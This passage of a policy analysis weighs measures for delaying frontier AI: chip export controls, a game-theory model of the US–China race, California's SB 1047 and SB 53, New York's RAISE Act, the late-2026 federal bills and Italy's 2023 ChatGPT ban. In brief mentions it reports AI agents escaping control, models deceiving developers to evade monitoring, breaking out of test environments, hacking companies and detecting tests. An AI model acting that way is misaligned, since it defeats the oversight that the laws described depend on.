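Others broke the law by smuggling chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI compute there. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. There are also signs of smuggling in customs records.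 In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, which recorded exports of only $0.6 billion (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

If the central estimate is right, smuggling increased China's stock of compute by half. Another Epoch AI estimate is that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the increase from smuggling equals about five months of growth. This is a serious leak, but one smuggler's chips resold for about twice the manufacturer's price, which suggests that the controls make chips scarce.

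The reversals may have harmed the policy as much as smuggling has. The brief ban on H20 sales gave China a reason to distrust American supply, and the United States gained little from lifting it because Beijing then restricted H20 imports. A September 2025 rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies lasted about six weeks before officials suspended it for a year (Federal Register, 2025). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months. Trump administration officials dispute that any gap existed, and Greenberg Traurig notes that the licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad dates from 2023.

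By 2026 some officials were pushing for chip sales that others were trying to stop. The head of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July he told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In November, BIS (2026) announced the new restrictions and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written them.

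### Far fewer chips, slightly weaker models

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. If each country's stock of compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a sevenfold gap puts China about 26 months behind in hardware.

The gap is much smaller for Chinese models. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months.

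Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today (2026)). But a few points on a test can take months to gain. Estimates of the gap in months are also imprecise, because companies release models weeks or months apart. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) points out that the estimate depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above or just below it.

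A large shortage of chips produces a fairly short delay for several reasons. Companies that are behind can copy methods the leaders have already shown to work. Chinese developers also rent machines abroad, which the 10% figure leaves out, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

None of this delayed the frontier, because the controls slowed developers who weren't at the frontier. The controls may even have sped up the arrival of more capable models slightly. The Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so these chips would equal about 13% of Nvidia's expected output that year. If American buyers took all of them instead, the method used above for state data centre bans suggests that the frontier would move forward by about 24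 days with all the chips used for frontier work, or by about two days with only a tenth used for it.

### What would have happened anyway

The United States would probably have had far more compute than China even without export controls, because its companies have more money. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But the controls clearly account for part of the gap, since Chinese companies spent billions on a deliberately weakened chip and paid smugglers for better ones.

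China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so three million H200s would have multiplied its stock by about 2.5. Chinese research could then have gone about 1.6 times as fast, by Gan's rule that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that China couldn't make that much computing power itself before 2028 or 2029. China might not have bought the chips, though, given how Beijing treated the H20.

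The controls' effect on the gap between US and Chinese models is harder to isolate. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls had begun, so it has no baseline from before them. Chinese developers also kept using chips they had bought legally, which would have delayed much of the effect.

Chip scarcity, which people often credit for the efficiency of Chinese models, gave Chinese companies more reason to save compute, but they would surely have looked for ways to do so anyway. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes compute-efficient Chinese models gaining users. By Epoch's rough figures, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025, used less than a hundredth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 and scored almost as high on Epoch's index (145 against 147). But efficiency also improved where chips were plentiful. OpenAI's GPT-5, released only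 a month after Grok 4, beat it with about an eighth of the compute.

### A free win or a push towards independence

Michael Dickens, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, thinks export controls have almost no downside. Safety advocates and many people who want American AI to move quickly support them, which leaves chipmakers as the only powerful opponents. Dickens argues that if fewer countries could build advanced AI, there would be less competitive pressure and a better chance of agreeing on a pause. He thinks the objection that controls will help China develop its own chips is too clever, because making something harder doesn't usually make it easier.

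Writing in Asterisk, Purser agrees that controls help in the short run, but argues that keeping them long-term speeds up the search for efficient chips and independent suppliers. But she also lists aggressive chip controls among the things Congress could do instead of a data centre moratorium.

Both sides can cite the record of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. After the H20 restrictions, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power (Epoch AI). Epoch AI describes a "flywheel" in which Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips use Huawei's, find the faults and help Huawei fix them.

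But Huawei's output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and much of it depends on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely on that memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The software is also weak. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

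Dickens therefore looks right about this decade. The controls increase China's desire for its own chips, but they withhold the machines and memory it needs to make them. Purser's argument gets stronger after that. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output rises from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 to between 12 and 18 million in 2030, though even that would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. An independent Chinese industry is a serious concern for someone who expects dangerous AI in 2040, but only a minor one for someone who expects it by 2030.

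An independent Chinese chip industry would also make better measures harder to carry out. Krueger's plan to replace training chips depends on a handful of factories, nearly all outside China, and a large Chinese industry would let Beijing block it. But the controls are only partly responsible for China's move toward independence. China was developing its own chips years before the AI boom, and it turned away the H20 when it could have bought it.

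### Why a race can be rational

The wider worry is that slowing AI in one country will let another take the lead. Joe Carlsmith discusses this in an essay on capability restraint, his term for deliberately holding back AI development so that safety work has time. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, but the essay gives his own views.

Suppose your country and a rival can each rush to build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival does, the chance is 60%, perhaps because you trust your own developers more. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the two countries end up sharing power.

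Carlsmith gives no values for the worlds where humanity survives, so the ones here are invented to make the choice easier to see. A world led by your country is worth 100, a shared one 75, one led by your rival 50, and extinction 0. The table shows the average value to you, assuming that each country is equally likely to finish first if both rush.

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
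| **You rush** | 35 | 50 |
| **You hold back** | 20 | 67.5 |

As in Grace's game, you do best by copying your rival. If your rival rushes, you should too, because you might finish first, which is safer and better for you. But if your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50% and makes the world only somewhat better if everyone survives.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. A hunter who expects the others to chase hares should chase hares too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, and Carlsmith thinks this may make it look more hopeless than it is.

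Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. If a world led by your rival were worth nothing and a shared one 50, holding back together would be worth 45 and rushing alone would still be worth 50. You would then rush whatever the rival did, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, it becomes a stag hunt once a rival-led world is worth more than about 11. An American official who thinks Chinese leadership would be nearly as bad as extinction is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who merely dislikes the idea is in a stag hunt.

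Carlsmith points out that the real situation could be worse than either game, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless and won't want an agreement. The situation could also be better, because if two reckless projects are more likely to cause extinction than one, holding back may be the best choice even when a rival rushes.

### Rules that bind one side

If a crude domestic rule takes your country out of the race while your rival keeps rushing, you go from 35 to 20 in the table, and the risk of extinction rises from 55% to 60%. This is the best argument against unilateral restrictions, and a good one against any rule strong enough to change who finishes first.

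Most of the measures discussed so far are too weak for that. A state data centre ban that delays American developers by ten hours barely reduces a seven-month lead. A one-year national halt would, by the earlier calculation, set them back 2.9 months by the time it ended, and 6.9 months a year later if they never made up the missing compute. The larger delay would erase nearly the whole lead, assuming that China isn't slowed too. (The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would also block most chip exports, which would slow China only as long as it still needed foreign chips.) Even a rule that only shortened the lead would leave less time for a pause near the end.

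A rule that binds only the rival does slightly better by the same calculation. If export controls make it certain that your country finishes first, the risk falls from 55% to 50%, which is still five times as high as when neither country rushes. Each 10-percentage-point fall in the rival's chance of winning lowers the risk of extinction by 1 point. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 points a month, ten months of frontier delay would lower the risk by the same amount, so the controls could be valuable even if they didn't slow the frontier. But this benefit depends entirely on the assumption that your developers are safer, so someone who thinks American and Chinese companies are equally reckless should expect no direct benefit.

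A country with a lead can also give some of it up to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". That could reduce the risk well below 50%, but neither export controls nor any other American law requires it, and American developers can use the time to move further ahead instead.

Chip controls could make cooperation with China either more or less likely. In a stag hunt, each side needs some reason to believe that the other will hold back. China's leaders may see the controls as proof that the United States intends to win, which would give them more reason to rush, and Carlsmith warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling. But a country with a seventh of its rival's compute might welcome an agreement to stop, since it would probably lose the race. If China's leaders don't believe in the danger at all, chip controls are one of the few ways to slow them without their consent.

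A safety group that supports export controls should therefore also want limits on American developers. The controls make those limits less risky by reducing the chance that a slowdown lets China overtake the United States. The limits would also give Beijing some evidence that the United States is not only trying to win the AI race.

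## California's SB 1047 and the narrower laws that followed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to limit frontier developers and reduce catastrophic AI risk, by about three to one in both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its supporters had already amended it several times to meet objections, and after the veto they settled for a much weaker law. Their experience tests the usual alternative to backing a crude bill, which is to work on a better one and accept what the legislature will pass.

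State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill with help from three organisations: the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster for academics. Scott Alexander reports on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that someone made a deal to combine the safety groups' requests with the cluster in one bill. The safety groups gave up little in this deal, because the cluster needed money from a later state budget.

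### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. The smallest computing cluster it regulated could perform 10^20 operations a second and would need about 12 days to reach the operations threshold. The bill gave developers of these models five main duties.

1. Before training, they had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety plan with any trade secrets removed.
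2. Before using the model for anything except training and testing it, they had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from weapons such as engineered viruses, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or from an AI acting largely on its own.
3. They could not use or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
4. From 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor every year.
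5. They had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

SB 1047's ban on using a dangerous model would also have covered use inside the company, unlike the review in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. A developer would have had to assess a model before using it to help develop the next one.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, those limits would be $100 million and $300 million.

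### Objections to the design

A compute threshold is easy to check and leaves small companies alone, but it measures danger only indirectly. Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the training compute. SB 1047, which set its threshold at 10^26 operations, would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking could have reached that threshold only if Grok 4 had used more than 10^28 operations, which is far above any serious estimate.

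The drafters expected some of this and required a state agency to revise the compute figure every year from 2027. But the agency couldn't have changed the $100 million condition, which would have risen only with inflation, so the bill could never have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train.

Critics also objected that a developer might have to pay for harm other people caused with its model. The final text excluded harms from information easily found elsewhere and harms to which the model didn't materially contribute. For other harms, it required developers to take "reasonable care" and let courts compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors. This partly answers the worry that vague duties burden only careful companies, because the comparison would count against a careless developer whose competitors were careful. If every developer were careless, though,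 the comparison would help all of them.

The effect on open models, which anyone can download and modify, was harder to fix. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that the shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI, but the final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled. A better objection is to the requirement that developers consider what a model could do after other people had modified it. A company can't take back a model it has published, and users can often remove its safeguards cheaply, so developers of the largest open models might have decided not to publish them. Someone worried about bioweapons may think that was the point, but it would have been a loss to outside researchers, including those who study safety.

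The bill's wording had at least one apparent mistake. The bill made developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models, but counted a fine-tuned copy (one that somebody has trained further) as a derivative only if the extra training cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition excluded the cheap modifications that people worried about most.

### Amendments and allies

LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists at least six amended versions of the bill between May and August. Legislators added the $100 million condition to reassure smaller companies. In August they replaced a proposed regulatory division with a smaller board, removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state, and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then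 supported the bill.

These were real concessions, but the bill kept the duties to test, audit and withhold dangerous models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes the same basic plan of safeguards overseen by a state body.

Even after the amendments, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and his company xAI supported it. With three of the biggest developers lobbying against it, it is hard to believe some opponents' claim that the bill was a plot by big AI companies to keep out competitors. In a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

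The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed the bill. Alexander thought its letter to the governor sounded as if the union objected to AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, and would support almost any law against AI. People in show business showed more interest in extinction in a later open letter. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who opposed the bill, noted that some of the actors who supported it dismissed catastrophic risk altogether.

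The actors' union backed SB 1047, a bill that already contained safety groups' goals, and its support doesn't seem to have changed what the bill required. This is a much better position for safety groups than in the campaigns against data centres, where they consider joining a cause that other people started. Ball still warned that an alliance with everybody who dislikes AI would turn the safety movement into a generic left-wing cause. He suggested splitting the bill up and trying to pass audits, whistleblower protections or transparency rules separately.

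### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models would give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic uses, without considering whether a model was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

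Alexander thinks these reasons were a pretext. Hardly anyone had opposed the bill because it exempted small models, and its opponents had demanded that exemption. He gives more weight to lobbying by wealthy technology investors, including one of Newsom's largest donors. His account is plausible but unproven, and it relies on anonymous supporters of the bill.

Newsom's point that small models can also be dangerous has held up fairly well. But it was a reason to widen the bill, and the veto left both large and small models without the safeguards. His complaint that the bill ignored how models are used is weaker, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework assistant.

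Some disappointed supporters of SB 1047 warned that the industry had rejected the most lenient law it would ever get, and that angrier people would write the next one. They were wrong at first, since the first laws that followed were narrower.

### What California and New York passed instead

Newsom appointed a group of experts, including Li, to advise on AI rules. Alexander doubted that anything would come of it, but Wiener used the group's recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which originally banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's law.

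| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | All developers of those models | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
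| Ban on use or release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None | Office in the state's financial regulator |

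The Carnegie Endowment describes the change as a shift from liability towards transparency. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks but, according to a California State Senate press release, creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. A single maximum penalty would be $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

SB 53 also keeps the crude compute threshold and makes it harder to correct. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the threshold, but under SB 53 a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

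In other respects the later laws are better designed, because they require less and define their requirements precisely. A court can tell whether a company has published a plan, but under SB 1047 it would have struggled to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk from a technology that nobody fully understands. Other legislators have copied the later laws' approach. Illinois lawmakers passed a transparency bill in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

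### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. California does not appear to have fined anyone under it by early December, and the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so there is little enforcement to judge. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own safety plan had promised. OpenAI said it had complied. If the accusation was right, SB 53 made the broken promise a possible offence.

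A more serious weakness is the definition of an incident. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the state laws mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, before a company has to report a "critical safety incident". They waive the harm requirement for some models that deceive their developers to escape control or monitoring.

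The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might therefore not have counted, unless the agents had used that kind of deception. SB 1047 would have required developers to report unrequested autonomous behaviour that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. That would have been a better way to learn about near misses.

In September, groups including Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that lawmakers still had little idea what those models could do. The groups were lobbying for a stronger law, so they had reason to stress the failures. But SB 53's disclosures were supposed to benefit people like them, and after nine months they were not satisfied.

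### Whether these laws delay anything

SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably do little to delay frontier AI development. They don't restrict chips, money or training runs, and a company can write its reports while a model is still training. Even if the paperwork delayed every release by three days, developers could use the new models internally in the meantime. If frontier development itself were delayed by three days, catastrophic AI risk would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, assuming an illustrative reduction of 0.1 points for each month of delay.

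SB 1047 could have caused more delay because its testing rules applied to internal use. Suppose the tests delayed each model a month longer than the company would have waited anyway. If the company could train its next model during that month, it would stay about a month behind. If it needed the finished model to help build the next one, it would fall another month behind with every generation. The second case becomes more realistic as AI does more of the research.

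Most frontier developers already tested their models, however, so the law would usually have added less than a month of delay. The larger benefit would have come in the rare case when testers found something alarming and the law stopped the company from using the model. Unlike a construction halt, that delay would have come when researchers had the dangerous system available to study.

### The case for small laws

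If weak laws barely delay AI, people who fear catastrophe need another reason to support them. Dickens, who supports export controls, gives several. Mandatory tests have a small chance of catching a catastrophic fault. Weak laws can also help governments build the capacity to enforce stronger ones, since a government must know who is able to do dangerous training before it can stop them. And weak laws can reveal frightening behaviour early enough for governments to react.

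Dickens is fairly sceptical about most of the measures in SB 53. Most frontier developers already had safety plans, and he thinks those plans fall far short of preventing extinction. A legal duty to follow a plan might even encourage a company to write one that promises nothing. Incident reports help only if something alarming happens, someone notices, and there is still time to act. Tests of dangerous abilities seem more useful to him, partly because later laws could order a shutdown when a model reaches a certain result. However, models are increasingly able to detect tests. He thinks whistleblower protection has no downside, though its benefit is probably small.

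He also sees two drawbacks to weak laws. Working on them takes time away from strong ones, and legislators who have passed one may feel they have dealt with AI. He gives less weight to the companies' argument that laws would crowd out the companies' own, more sensible rules, because he doesn't trust them to adopt such rules. He concludes that weak laws are good but strong ones are much better, so he would rather work on the strong ones.

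How much a group gives up by supporting a bill depends on what that support involves. Dickens points out that a public statement supporting SB 53 took little effort and didn't hurt any stronger bill, since none was competing with it. A group that spent a year and most of its budget on SB 53 would need a better reason, such as believing that the law would lead to something stronger.

### One foot in the door

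Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of that belief. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Of those who hadn't been approached before, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. One explanation is that agreeing to the small request makes people think of themselves as helpful.

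In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed 15 years of such experiments. A typical study compares people who first receive a small request with people who receive only the large one. Their meta-analysis, which combined the studies' results on a common scale, found a small effect at best, and many experiments showed no effect or the opposite one. Dickens considers this the most rigorous research he found on the question, and calls his own evidence on whether small laws lead to larger ones inconclusive.

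Even if the effect were strong, we could infer little from it about legislatures. The experiments mostly test whether one person will do two favours for a stranger, often within days. A second AI law may come years after the first, after many legislators have left and the industry has hired more lobbyists. A senator who voted for SB 53 may come to think of herself as someone who regulates AI, but she has only one vote.

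A small first law can also lead to further laws in ways that don't apply to householders. It can create an office whose staff learn the subject and ask for more power, or give drafters a definition to copy. These effects seem more promising than a change in how legislators see themselves, but the experiments don't measure them.

### The federal bills of late 2026

In December 2026, Congress was considering three substantial bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

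| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Two Democrats and Rep. Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval for each release | Models must meet government standards |
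| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Regulator can impose them |
| Status on 4 December | Revised version published | Newly introduced | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what supporters of delaying frontier AI would want. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models improve or how much the company puts into developing them. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. The act includes stronger versions of the provisions SB 53 left out, and adds a power to limit the pace of development that SB 1047 did not have.

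The bill's main fault is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, it will have nearly quadrupled by then.

None of the three is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce their bills again. President Trump would then have to sign one, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

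### What caused them

The order of events seems to support taking small first steps. California passed a weak law, SB 53, in 2025, New York followed, and a year later members of Congress proposed strong ones. California's legislators also went further on 7 December 2026, when they introduced a package that would temporarily halt work on self-improving AI and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). They had dropped the shutdown requirement when they settled for SB 53.

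But strong federal proposals came before the weak state laws had any effect. By October 2025, before SB 53 was in force, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory government testing for models above a compute threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In the months after California acted, the White House dismissed the risks and tried to block state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in the White House's position to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

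The sponsors also cited events when explaining their bills. In her office's November announcement of the SAFE AI Act, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs spoke of models breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited experts' warnings and rogue agents. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, but these reasons fit the timing much better than the influence of SB 53 does.

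The state laws may have helped in a more modest way, by giving Congress definitions to copy. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the definitions in a federal draft from June were close to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft's sponsors turned the core of its 269 pages into the first FRONTIER Act in seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace* presents that speed as impressive. Ready-made definitions probably saved some time once members wanted to act, but they don't explain why members wanted to.

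SB 53's whistleblower protections might also have contributed. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September cited several whistleblowers as well as that summer's incidents. Nobody seems to have established whether any of these whistleblowers spoke up because the law protected them, but if so, SB 53 had the effect Dickens hopes weak laws will have.

There is little evidence of regulation fatigue so far either, at least in California, where legislators have already passed one AI safety law and are asking for a much stronger one. Congress hasn't passed a weak law that would test the idea, but it might. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would prevent stronger rules later.

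Dickens saw little downside to backing SB 53 because no stronger bill was competing with it, but that won't be true in the new Congress. Suppose the SAFE AI Act would lower catastrophic AI risk by 2 percentage points and has a 5% chance of passing, while a weaker bill would lower it by 0.3 points and has a 30% chance. Their expected reductions in risk are then almost the same, at 0.10 and 0.09 points. A safety group could reasonably endorse both, but if passing the weaker bill would end the SAFE AI Act's chances, the group should not support the weaker bill until the SAFE AI Act has clearly failed.

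## Europe's rules: Italy's ChatGPT ban and the EU AI Act

While Congress debates whether to give a regulator power over frontier models, European officials already have some. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, kept ChatGPT out of the country for four weeks. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine frontier developers under the AI Act. Both measures apply mainly to the sale and use of AI rather than the training of new models.

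### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities temporarily limit data processing.

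*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's four complaints. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking users in Italy.

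Only the complaint about training could have affected frontier development. OpenAI doesn't train a separate model for Italy, so if it couldn't lawfully use people's data, it might have had to change how it trained every model. But in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April, none of which required it to retrain or withdraw a model. OpenAI had to publish a notice about its use of data, provide forms for objecting and for correcting errors, and ask users their age. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, but it could cite their consent or its own "legitimate interest" instead.

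ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April with the new notices, an objection form and an age check (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). OpenAI also made many of the changes across Europe (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). The ban therefore worked fairly well as a privacy measure. It also showed that a frontier developer will change its product within a month to get back into one medium-sized market, which is useful to know for anyone who wants regulators to make safety demands.

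The Garante's later proceedings were less successful. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, again partly for failing to show a legal basis for training (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court annulled the fine in March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. As PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains, the GDPR gives a company with a European headquarters one lead regulator, and Ireland's had taken over responsibility for OpenAI nine months before the fine. The annulled fine was the only one of its kind in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

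After three years, the courts still hadn't answered the one question in the case that could have mattered for frontier models. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the GDPR to give developers more certainty when they train on public data. PPC Land attributes the proposal partly to years of inconsistent enforcement by national regulators. Attempts to restrict training may have caused a mild backlash, in that they helped to produce a proposal to loosen the rules.

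### What Italian programmers did without it

The best evidence on the ban's effects comes from David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University. They studied activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and wrote two versions of their paper, with rather different results.

People usually quote the first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), for its finding that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50%. The paper compares 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. The 50% figure refers to the chance that a programmer would publish a release, a finished version of some software, on a given day. In the first two working days after the ban, this chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%, among Italians who listed a company or other organisation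 on their profile. Their total activity did not clearly fall, nor did the output of programmers who listed no organisation, and releases had recovered by the third working day.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first version. It used data on more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. This time they found no significant effect on total output.

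| Group in Italy | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| All users | No significant change in output, but they resolved fewer issues (reported bugs and requests) |
| Less experienced users (accounts opened in 2017 or later) | About 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes |
| More experienced users | No significant change in output. The daily chance of resolving an issue fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2%, but the evidence for this is weak |

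It is odd that losing a tool would help beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of early 2023 distracted them or gave them wrong answers that they couldn't recognise. Models have improved a lot since then, so a ban today would probably have a different effect. The gain shrank within days, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant powered by OpenAI, throughout the ban.

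Many Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. The searches don't prove that anyone used these networks, but Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that about 9% more people in Italy connected to Tor, an anonymity network, through its unlisted entry points. They estimated both effects by comparing Italy with other EU countries.

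All these figures measure the effects of losing access to an existing product. The ban did not slow frontier development, because OpenAI kept its researchers, chips and training data, and lost at most a month of Italian subscriptions. A safety campaigner who supported the ban to delay AI would have got no delay, and many Italians would have been inconvenienced.

### How the AI Act sorts AI

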